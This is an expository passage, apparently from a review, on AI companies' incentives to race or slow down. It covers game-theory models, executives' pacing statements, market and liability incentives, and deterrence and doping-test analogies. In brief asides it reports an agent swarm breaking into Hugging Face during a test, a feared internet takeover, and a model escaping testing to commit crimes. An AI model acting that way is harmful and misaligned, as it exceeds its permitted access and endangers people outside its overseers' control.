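Doubt about whether a rival is rational does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. If news takes two years on average and the other numbers stay the same, the outcome depends on the probability each firm gives to the other being rational. Below about 9%, both always race and disaster is certain. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together or race forever, since neither is willing to stop first. Above 17%, stopping first can be worthwhile even against a rival that waits for news. If each firm gives the other a 50% chance of being rational,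 the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%.

Those low thresholds rise quickly when firms are impatient. If firms discount the future at 50% a year, the formulas raise the thresholds from 9% to 26% and from 17% to 72%. A company that needs to show investors revenue soon would therefore have to trust its rivals much more before it stopped first.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can even do harm when trust is low. Suppose each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational. If news takes longer than about two years and four months, rational firms can still agree to stop on the same day. With quicker news, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and since both do this, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months. A monitoring scheme that only partly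 improves detection could therefore leave two distrustful firms worse off.

All of these results depend on the danger ending when development stops. If existing models remain dangerous, a firm that pauses still faces that risk, so it weighs the gain from advancing only against the extra danger that advancing adds. When the existing danger is high, the race lasts longer, because a firm that expects to be ruined anyway has little left to protect.

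### Three levels of danger

In the second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), existing models do remain dangerous, but safety research can catch up with them. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. The leading firm's capability poses no danger while it stays at or below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as researchers learn more and institutions prepare. Above the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

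The outcome depends on three rates: α, the rate at which a firm's own development at full speed raises its profits; β, the rate at which its rival's development lowers them; and g, the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. In the simplest case, the danger has the same rate, λ, at any distance above the threshold.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can sustain racing but not lasting joint pacing.
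- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they can sustain either.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing but not constant racing.

The lower cut-off is the extra growth in profits that each firm gets when both race rather than pace. When the danger is smaller than that, two profit-seeking firms would choose to race even if they could sign a binding agreement. The upper cut-off is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone, which is larger because its rival doesn't slow down to compensate. When the danger exceeds this loss, a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

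The table applies the cut-offs to firms whose own development raises profits by 20% a year and whose rival's development lowers them by 10%.

| Speed of safety research, as a share of full speed | Only racing if the yearly danger is below | Only pacing if the yearly danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 16% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 80% | 2% | 4% |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. Spending on safety research therefore reduces the danger directly and also makes competitors more willing to hold back.

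Between the cut-offs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a firm with a small lead tries slowing down while its rival races throughout. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That 1.5% loss is enough to keep a profit-seeking firm racing, even though it would give up far more profit to avoid a disaster.

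The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep to a slow pace, whereas the companies in Gan's model would break a joint promise to slow down. In one arrangement, both firms go slowly until either speeds up, which starts a race that never ends. A firm tempted to speed up has to weigh its brief advantage against everything it would lose in that race. When the danger is between the cut-offs, the threat of a race is credible because racing is each firm's best reply to a rival that races.

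Slowing down can become impossible if companies start too late, even when the danger is high. If capability is far above the safety threshold, a pause means a long wait without growth while the danger continues, so the leader prefers to keep racing. Companies that expect to slow down eventually therefore have reason to agree on it before capability gets that far.

### Progress that rivals can't see

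AI companies build and use models internally before they release them, so a company can speed up without its rivals knowing. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly stops holding back can race throughout the lag. By the time its rival finds out and responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can never close, even at full speed.

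The greater the danger, the longer the lag the firms can tolerate. If safety research moves at half speed, as in the middle row of the table, and the firms discount the future at 15% a year, then under the formula a danger of 5.5% a year allows pacing only when the lag is no longer than about one year. The limit is two years at 6% and almost five at 7%. Below 5% no lag is short enough, and above 10% the firms can sustain pacing whatever the lag.

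Hidden progress therefore matters most when the danger is just large enough to make cooperation worthwhile. A company may even gain by disclosing its own progress, because its rivals can then keep moving slowly without fearing a surprise. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, to reveal internal progress before release.

### Knowing how strong a rival is, and knowing what it is doing

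Armstrong and colleagues found that a race usually becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, which seems to contradict the case for openness. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) attributes much of that result to the assumption that the slightest lead wins. In its model, a stronger performance raises the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and the decisiveness of a small advantage can vary.

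Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. Competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less, because neither gains much from cutting safety, but those who discover that they are close may cut it a great deal. The danger is the stronger effect when a tiny advantage decides the race. When chance plays a larger part, the safety benefit is stronger, and the race is often safer if all capabilities are public than if each competitor knows only its own. The leading AI companies overtake one another within weeks, which suggests that a small advantage is not very decisive at present. It could become decisive if one company's models began to improve themselves much faster than its rivals' models.

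Emery and colleagues also let the loser's AI contribute to the danger. For most plausible parameter values, the race becomes riskier the more the loser's AI contributes, because losers are usually the weaker competitors, which cut safety most, and because each competitor can leave some of the safety work to the others. Fudenberg and Koh's models count only the leading firm's technology, so their conclusions may not hold if the losers' technology matters too.

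The rest of the disagreement comes from what competitors can do with the information. A team that chooses only once can use it only to decide how much safety to give up. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models keep making choices, so one can stop when it learns that the other has stopped, or respond when it sees the other speed up. Public rankings don't show whether a rival is holding back. An inspector could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed speed without publishing its exact capabilities. This would give rivals the information that supports restraint while revealing less about how close the contest is.

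### What the heads of AI companies have said

The heads of two leading companies have described a position much like the one in these models. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

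Eight months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He did not ask them to stop training models. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, and he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

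His plan has three steps. Each frontier developer first admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it is keeping its commitments. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. This order fits Fudenberg and Koh's results, because it starts with detection and leaves the least trusted rivals until last.

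Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed publicly and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Altman also told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down, according to Gibson (2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). The company had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), they include required risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

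These statements show that company heads see a coordination problem, or at least want others to think so. They are weaker evidence that anyone will slow down. Agreeing in public requires almost no sacrifice, and a company that intended to keep racing would also want its rivals to believe in a slowdown. Delaying a model requires a larger sacrifice, so OpenAI's delay is better evidence than Altman's words. Anthropic's only unilateral promise in September was to admit evaluators. It did not promise to slow down before its competitors.

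### Foreign rivals

The most common objection to pacing is that China won't slow down. Grech reports that President Trump rejected the idea within days because he thought it would give China an advantage, and that he called the premise a "sick conspiracy". Amodei also takes the problem seriously. He supports an outright pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

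Fudenberg and Koh think both of their models may also describe competition between the United States and China. If so, the main obstacles to restraint are trust and detection. Each government would have to believe that the other might stop, and would need to see inside data centres on the other's territory. Otherwise, the models predict that the two would race, even if one side had good intentions.

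A country that is ahead has some room to slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leader can wait while the follower races to catch up, and the danger doesn't rise because it depends on the leader's technology. The leader could use that time for safety research and decide what to do when the follower draws level. But Raschka estimates that the best open Chinese model was only 93 days behind in early December. That is much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for, and a careless follower might cause harm well before it catches up.

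How much a country would lose by giving up its lead is also uncertain. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks why anyone would assume that the United States could still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh these advantages. Like Grace, he doubts that people have checked what the winner would receive.

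### Leaders who gain from a slowdown

Other critics suspect the motives of the companies calling for restraint. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, thinks slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed slowing it, and that he wasn't worried enough to delay taking the company public. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can restrain a company unless a government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

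A slowdown could benefit the leaders, as critics say, but that doesn't mean it would fail. In both models by Fudenberg and Koh, firms hold back because it is profitable, and an agreement that served nobody's interests wouldn't last. But the models have only two firms and no newcomers. In a real market, a rule that kept newcomers out would raise the leaders' profits even if AI posed no danger, so outsiders can learn little about the danger from a leader's support for such a rule. They could learn more if the rule restricted the leader most, as a limit on the most capable models would.

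### Disagreement about the danger

The predictions of these models depend on how large the danger is, and people in the industry disagree about it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote in posts that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030 (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Trent reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years.

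An estimated 10% risk over ten years amounts to only about 1% a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's lower cut-off, two firms that cared only about profits would keep racing at that level of risk if racing made their profits grow even two percentage points a year faster than pacing. In the scenario Gan uses, companies at full speed face a 75% risk over 18 months. That yearly rate is almost ninety times as high, and shared danger would restrain them much more. A company that holds back at the lower level must care about more than its profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms also count the harm to everyone else.

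Both of their models assume that the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is. If they disagree, a company that thinks the danger is small will keep going, and a more worried rival can't easily tell it apart from the "crazy" type that never stops. Firms may therefore distrust each other even when all are rational. Sharing evidence about the danger could then help as much as monitoring. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and he wanted companies to start designing them before the government got involved.

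## The view that customers, staff and courts reward safety

Most companies earn money from safety work, but the models of racing and shared danger include only one benefit to the developer, a lower chance of disaster. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which gain a great deal by reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, industry standards, courts and customers penalize their failures. They think these pressures raise the "bottom" to a level that most people accept, and that AI companies face the same pressures in a weaker form.

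If pressure from customers, staff and courts is strong enough, a shortcut lowers a developer's chance of winning even when there is no inspector or fine. Suppose skipping some tests would raise that chance from 50% to 60% by saving time. If news of the skipped tests then drives away enough customers and researchers to lower the chance by 12 percentage points, it falls to 48%.

The drug industry is weaker support for this view than it appears. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, and Askell and colleagues don't separate the effect of that rule from the effects of customers and courts. They also acknowledge that drug companies may avoid safety shortcuts for some reason nobody has identified.

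### How a safer model earns more

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how a market would behave without a regulator when one company provides a language model and several competing firms build it into their products. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency would then suffer a damaged reputation or a penalty, while the provider would bear none of the harm directly.

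The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then negotiates a fee for using it and decides how much safety training to add with its own data. Finally, the agencies compete for travellers.

The provider has a reason to invest in safety even though it doesn't pay for accidents. A safer model saves each agency money, so the agency will pay more for it. The provider's training helps every agency at once, so the reward grows with the number of customers.

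But the provider has to share the benefit. Suppose some extra training would cost it $60 and save the agencies $100. Together they would gain $40, but a provider that can bargain for only half the saving would receive $50 and so lose $10. The resulting shortfall in training can be large. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power and has to quadruple its data to double the data's value to the agencies. Under Tsoy's formulas for subscription fees, it then does about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise everyone's joint profit, as long as the agencies also do some of their own.

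Each agency aims for a total amount of safety training, T, given by

T = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here b is the cost of accidents with very little training, β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases, λ is the price of a unit of training, and A is how much an agency's profit rises when its cost per sale falls by one unit. The agency adds enough training to bring the total to T, or none if the provider has already done more than that.

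Competition affects T through A. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can win business from the others. The industry as a whole doesn't gain from this shift, because the others lose the business that the agency wins. Competing agencies therefore do more safety training than they would if they agreed to maximise their joint profit. The table shows the results for firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), with β set at 1 and the number of consumers fixed.

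| Competing firms | Share of a firm's gain that comes from its rivals | Safety training compared with the best level for joint profit | Safety training compared with a market of two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 15% more | the same |
| 5 | 57% | 53% more | 17% less |
| 10 | 75% | 100% more | 33% less |

Competition raises safety investment only relative to what the same firms would choose together. As the last column shows, a firm in a crowded market does less safety training than a firm with one rival, because it sells less and so gains less from lowering its costs.

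### Fines, subsidies and audits

A regulator can increase safety training, T, by making accidents more expensive. When β is 1, doubling the cost of accidents increases safety training by 41% and cuts the accident rate by 29%. A subsidy that halves the price of the agencies' training has the same effect but uses public money. Fines reduce profits, so they may also slow the adoption of AI.

Audits do not always make the chatbots safer. If an auditor requires the provider to do more training while the agencies are still adding their own, the agencies cut back by exactly the amount the provider's work saves them. Safety stays the same, although the industry may spend less to reach it. A minimum standard makes the finished product safer only if it is higher than the level the firms would reach anyway. If it is much higher, the firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.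 Tsoy assumes that every audit works perfectly.

The model is good evidence about ordinary mistakes, but it leaves out most of what worries people about a race. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The provider has no competitor in the main version, and safety training neither delays it nor makes its AI less useful. Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower fees without changing safety investment, because rivals would only give each agency a better alternative when it negotiates. This holds if providers compete on price, but it doesn't cover cases where an extra month of testing lets a rival release first.

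The clearest real-world example of customers rewarding safety is the demand for chatbots that don't invent facts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that unreliable answers keep businesses from using AI where mistakes are expensive, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Fierce competition should therefore lead developers to do plenty of work on it.

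### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei, who has described Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", gives staff and rivals a larger role than customers. In his account, when one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, others come under pressure to match it. They can also adopt the safety methods it publishes. The term doesn't refer to hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

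Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. He says many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He says he has sometimes seen a similar effect from customers and the media.

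This mechanism is plausible because a company notices at once when it loses a sought-after researcher. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and his account makes his own company look good. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it. A rival adopting a burdensome practice would be better evidence. Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators may be such a case, but the Hugging Face break-in had given OpenAI separate reasons to let outsiders in.

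Imitation also weakens the reward for going first, because a practice that every company has adopted no longer attracts recruits to the company that began it. Trout notes the same problem with safety research, which one developer pays for in advance and its competitors can then use. A developer that cared only about profit would therefore do too little of it. The race to the top works best when the leader wants others to copy it for reasons other than market rewards, as Amodei does.

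Amodei also admits that the leading company, which has the most influence over the others, speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. He accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He thinks the company's record justifies the strategy, but this is hard to check because nobody can observe how fast or how carefully the other companies would have moved without Anthropic.

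### When courts make the developer pay

Courts can reward safety even where customers and recruits don't. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident causes harm of 100 and a company can choose no care, moderate care or high care. The last column of the table below is a variation on that example in which the company has assets of only 50.

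| Care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Total expected cost to a company that can pay 100 | Total expected cost to a company that can pay 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 13 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 14 | 10 |

The company that can pay in full chooses moderate care, which is best for society because it minimizes the total cost of precautions and expected harm. The poorer company does best by taking no care. Moderate care would cost it 3 and prevent expected harm of 5, but it would save only 2.5, because the other half of the benefit would go to victims it couldn't have compensated. In this example, a company stops taking care when its assets fall below 60.

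Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. That person may be careless, and may also take up an activity that isn't worth its danger. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the company can't lose more than it owns.

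A rich company has the same problem if the possible harm is large enough. If the accident in the table did harm of 1,000 instead of 100, the total cost to society would be 150 with no care, 103 with moderate care and 86 with high care, so high care would be best. But a company with assets of 100 would still face expected costs of 15, 13 and 14, so it would still choose moderate care.

A company's decision to take care depends on what it stands to lose, so the liability rule matters too. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care pays nothing, even if an accident happens. If a court regards moderate care as proper, the company with assets of 50 can spend 3 on care and avoid an expected payment of 7.5, so it takes care. The same would be true if its assets were anything above 20. For AI, however, a court would first have to decide what proper care is, and there is no agreement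 on how much testing is enough.

Compulsory insurance is another remedy. A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy cover voluntarily, because part of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear. In Shavell's example, that part is seven tenths. If the law requires insurance and the insurer can see how careful the company is, a careless company pays a higher premium every year, even before anything has gone wrong. If the insurer can't see this, insurance may make the company less careful.

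Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from 2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, while many start-ups probably couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has become much better able to pay since it went public. But an AI catastrophe could do far more than $20 billion in damage.

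Trout also doubts that ability to pay is the main problem. He suspects that Altman and Musk wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks competition for market share affects them more.

### What buyers can't see

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Developers keep much of what they know private. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders rarely check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and that there is no standard way to do so.

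Published test scores don't reliably show buyers how safe a model is. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests, so a buyer comparing the scores would have seen little difference.

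Buyers can learn about common faults by using a product, but they learn little about rare disasters that way. If one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance, the first has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years and the second a 99% chance. Customers would probably see two clean records and have no reason to pay more for the safer product.

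### Harm that doesn't reach the seller

Even a well-informed customer may not pay to protect other people. Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. If an AI coding agent brings down a client's systems, the client can complain, leave or sue for breach of contract. If a model escapes during testing and commits crimes on other people's computers, the victims may never have bought anything from the developer, so they can't take their business elsewhere and depend on the courts or the government.

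Going to court may not help people harmed by AI. Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread among the model's developer, the company that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user. Some harms are also too diffuse for a lawsuit. Askell and colleagues give the example of people losing trust in what they read online.

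Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. When the question gave biased decisions as an example of a safety problem, fewer of them said it should have "much more" priority. He takes this as a sign that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. The survey is weak evidence for that, because it asked experts what they wanted and didn't measure what companies spend.

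The structure of the industry may also discourage investment in safety. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that competing firms tend to spend too little on safety when development is expensive, each additional sale costs little, and a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. AI meets all three conditions. Suppose a safety feature costs $10 million to develop and lets a company charge each customer $1 more. One company with 15 million customers would build it, but two companies with 7.5 million each would not. The same report adds that reputational damage could outweigh these pressures in the long run, though this is a weaker deterrent for a start-up whose investors want rapid growth.

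Customers and courts give developers the strongest incentive to prevent frequent faults that hurt paying users, and the weakest to prevent rare catastrophes that hurt everyone else. A developer can therefore compete hard on reliability while neglecting the dangers that worry people who hold the racing view. Askell and colleagues think the incentive could fail almost completely if progress came in a sudden leap. A company that expected to pull years ahead of its competitors could use its new system to undermine them or seize resources, and would have little need for its customers' approval.

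## The view that the chance of being caught decides

People who hold the fourth view think the chance of being caught matters more to a developer than the size of the prize or the closeness of its rivals. An inspector may discover a shortcut that customers never hear about and so can't punish. If a breach of the safety rules is likely to be discovered, and would hurt the developer more than it helps, developers may follow the rules even in an intense race. This argument applies only where a law or a promise sets a standard that a developer could break.

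### Rare inspections and large fines

The economic theory of deterrence goes back to an essay from 1968, reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if it promises them more than any other use of their time and resources. An offence that would bring in Y, with a probability p of a conviction that costs f, is worth

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

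where U is the value the offender puts on a sum of money.

An offender who is indifferent to risk responds only to the expected fine, p × f. A 10% chance of losing 100 deters as well as a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Catching and convicting people takes police officers, judges and juries, while raising the fine costs almost nothing. A government facing such offenders would therefore do best to make convictions very rare and fines very large.

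Raising a fine beyond what a company can pay adds no deterrence, as with Shavell's judgment-proof companies. Becker's advice also depends on how offenders feel about risk. If they face a 10% chance of losing 100, doubling either the chance or the loss raises the expected loss from 10 to 20. Doubling the loss deters people who dislike risk more than doubling the chance does, and the reverse is true for people who enjoy risk. Judges and early statistical studies had found that the chance of conviction had the larger effect, so Becker inferred that criminals on the whole enjoy risk.

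### Why certainty deters more than severity

Later research supports the finding but not necessarily Becker's explanation. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews this research and concludes that the chance of arrest deters crime much more reliably than the severity of the punishment. He gives little weight to the early studies that compared American states, because they couldn't separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment. He relies more on studies of sudden changes in sentencing or policing.

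Longer sentences had small effects or none. In California, people who faced 25 years or more in prison for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who didn't. Heavier sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida didn't offend measurably less when they turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts.

Extra policing worked better. During terrorism alerts in Washington, police presence reportedly rose by half and crime fell. In a randomised experiment, doubling patrols where crime was highest reduced calls to the police about crime by 6% to 13%.

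Nagin suggests that an arrest can damage a person's job, friendships and standing whatever the sentence. Suppose these losses come to 50 units and the sentence adds another 50. Doubling the chance of arrest would double the expected loss, while doubling the sentence would raise it by only half. The first change would therefore deter more, even if criminals didn't enjoy risk. The punishment must still be unpleasant. In another experiment, people with unpaid court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent spell in jail, even a short one.

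These findings may not fully apply to companies. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being present where it might happen, and he finds little evidence that better investigations afterwards make much difference. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Skipping a safety test is more like fraud than robbery, because it happens out of sight. If the comparison holds, an assessor working inside a company should deter shortcuts better than an investigator who arrives after an accident.

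In a contest, disqualification has the same effect as the personal cost of an arrest, because it adds a loss that does not depend on the size of the fine. For the racer in the opening example, with a prize of 100 and a fine of 20, a 10% chance of being caught gave an expected penalty of 8. Doubling the chance raises that to 16, while doubling the fine raises it only to 10. *Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank-Order Tournaments* (Stowe and Gilpatric, 2010) cites an experiment in which contestants also responded more to the probability of an audit than to the size of the penalty.

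### Two racers who can both cheat

That racer had a clean rival. Now suppose that both racers can cheat and that an inspector catches each cheater with probability q, independently of the other. A lone cheater still wins 60% of the time, so a clean racer facing a cheater wins 40%. If both cheat or both stay clean, each wins half the time.

The result depends on what happens to the prize when the inspector disqualifies the winner. The organisers can withhold it, or they can give it to the runner-up if the inspector hasn't caught the runner-up too.

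| | Rival is clean | Rival cheats, forfeited prize is lost | Rival cheats, forfeited prize passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of staying clean | 50 | 40 | 40 + 60q |
| Value of cheating | 60 − 80q | 50 − 70q | 50 − 20q − 50q² |
| Cheating pays when q is below | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.117 |

If the forfeited prize is lost, a racer that cheats against another cheat keeps its winnings with probability 1 − q and pays the fine with probability q. Cheating is then worth 50(1 − q) − 20q, or 50 − 70q, which is more than 40 when q is below 10/70, about 0.143.

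If the prize passes on, a clean racer wins outright 40% of the time. The cheat finishes first in the other 60%, and the inspector then hands the clean racer the prize with probability q. A cheat can inherit the prize too, but only if it escapes detection itself, so cheating is worth

100 × (1 − q) × (0.5 + 0.5q) − 20q = 50 − 20q − 50q²

The two options are equal when 50q² + 80q − 10 = 0, so q is about 0.117. Both are then worth about 47.

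The threshold is lower when the prize passes on because a clean racer gains more from a rival's disqualification than a cheat does. A clean racer finishes behind a cheat more often than another cheat would, and the inspector can't disqualify it. If q is 0.12, passing on the prize adds 7.2 to the value of staying clean and only 5.3 to the value of cheating.

Withholding the prize can also lead racers to cheat only because they suspect each other of cheating. If q is 0.13, each racer does what it expects the other to do. Both prefer the clean outcome, which is worth 50 to each, compared with about 41 if both cheat. If the prize passes on instead, neither would cheat at that level of inspection. *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Curry and Mongrain, 2007) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, where giving the prize to the best contestant who didn't cheat makes this kind of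 mutual cheating less likely and reduces the monitoring needed to keep everyone honest.

If customers leave a developer caught taking safety shortcuts and go to its competitors, the market transfers the prize to those competitors without anyone having to organise it. If the scandal makes customers stop using AI altogether, no developer gets the prize, and the competitors have less reason to avoid shortcuts.

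The timing of inspections also matters. Stowe and Gilpatric find that when an organiser lacks the resources to stop all cheating, auditing both contestants or neither works better than auditing them separately. If q is 0.11 in the example where the prize passes on, both racers always cheat under separate audits. Under joint audits, a cheat who escapes can't inherit the prize from one who is caught, because either both are audited or neither is. If the two racers behave alike, each then cheats only about 22% of the time, with the same number of audits.

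### Leaders and laggards

Being behind seems to make cheating more tempting, since a laggard has less to lose from disqualification. In a version of the example, the leader wins 70% of the time when both racers are clean, and cheating alone adds ten percentage points to either racer's chance of winning. Cheating against a clean rival then benefits the leader when q is below 0.10 and the laggard when q is below 0.167. An inspector who wanted to keep both clean could therefore examine the leader less often than the laggard. Stowe and Gilpatric find that this kind of unequal auditing costs less than auditing both contestants equally.

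When audits are rare, however, the leader in the model has more incentive to cheat than the laggard does. A laggard who cheats can close the gap, and in a close contest the leader gains a lot by cheating too. If the leader cheats first, the laggard may be so far behind that cheating hardly helps.

Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, shows how this can hurt the leader. Just before competing, two athletes each secretly decide whether to take a drug. Suppose the favourite wins 80% of the time if both or neither take it, but if only one takes it, that athlete always wins. An athlete who takes the drug loses the equivalent of 45% of the value of winning, through the health risk, the expense and a dislike of cheating.

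If the favourite never took the drug, the underdog would take it. If the favourite always took it, the underdog would not, and the favourite would no longer need it. Each athlete therefore has to be unpredictable. Under Berentsen's formulas, the favourite takes the drug 58% of the time and the underdog 42%, but the favourite's chance of winning still falls from 80% to 73%.

Testing can give the underdog a new reason to dope. Under the Olympic rules that Berentsen studied, athletes who tested positive were disqualified and received the same penalty regardless of where they finished. An athlete with no hope of beating the favourite might still win if the favourite failed a test, so they might dope to improve their odds. Over part of the range Berentsen considers, a larger penalty makes the favourite dope less and the underdog dope more.

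False positives also limit how large the penalty can be. If tests sometimes wrongly flag clean athletes, a severe penalty may drive weak but honest athletes out of the sport. Berentsen proposes penalising winners who test positive more heavily than losers who do, who might only be disqualified. A clean underdog rarely wins, so a false positive rarely leads to the heavier penalty, but a doped underdog risks it when the drug works. If organisers can raise the winner's penalty enough, this scheme needs fewer tests than a uniform penalty. O'Sullivan, in *Asymmetric Doping Effects and Sanctions in Sporting Contests*, finds that penalties in fixed proportion to the prizes can also keep both athletes clean.

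Curry and Mongrain likewise recommend monitoring the winner more than the loser. This is compatible with watching laggards more closely before the contest, when they have more reason to cheat. The winner deserves more attention afterwards because only the winner has profited. A developer that unexpectedly overtook its rivals would deserve attention for both reasons.

### What doping tests miss

Sport has rules, large penalties and extensive testing, but the tests seem to miss most doping. At the 2011 World Championships in Athletics, 0.5% of tests were positive. In an anonymous survey at the same event, an estimated 43.6% of athletes admitted doping in the past year. At the Pan-Arab Games that December, the figures were 3.6% and 57.1%, according to the review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

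The survey protected athletes by making it impossible to tell what any one answer meant. A private random draw determined whether each athlete answered the question about doping or a harmless one, such as whether a birthday fell in the spring. Suppose that 1,000 athletes take part, half of them answer a birthday question, and half of those should truthfully say yes, giving 250 yeses. If 350 athletes say yes in total, the other 100 must come from the 500 who answered the doping question, which implies that 20% doped.

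In *Hidden figures* (2022), Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues doubt the high estimates. They analysed a second survey that 1,203 athletes completed at the same championships. It listed four statements about birthdays and one about doping, and athletes reported only how many were true. On average, two of the birthday statements should be true, so any excess over two in the average answer comes from doping. This method put the share of dopers at 21.2%, with an uncertainty range of 9.7% to 32.7%. It also suggested that almost a third of athletes hadn't followed the instructions.

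The method of asking seems to explain much of the gap between the surveys. Petróczi and colleagues report that when other researchers put both kinds of question to a different group, the estimates were 55.4% and 12.8%. A reply, *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, defends the original survey and argues that the second set of answers is also compatible with a high rate. It estimates that the share at the athletics championships was 30% or more. The true figure is uncertain, but even 9.7% would be 19 times the rate of positive tests.

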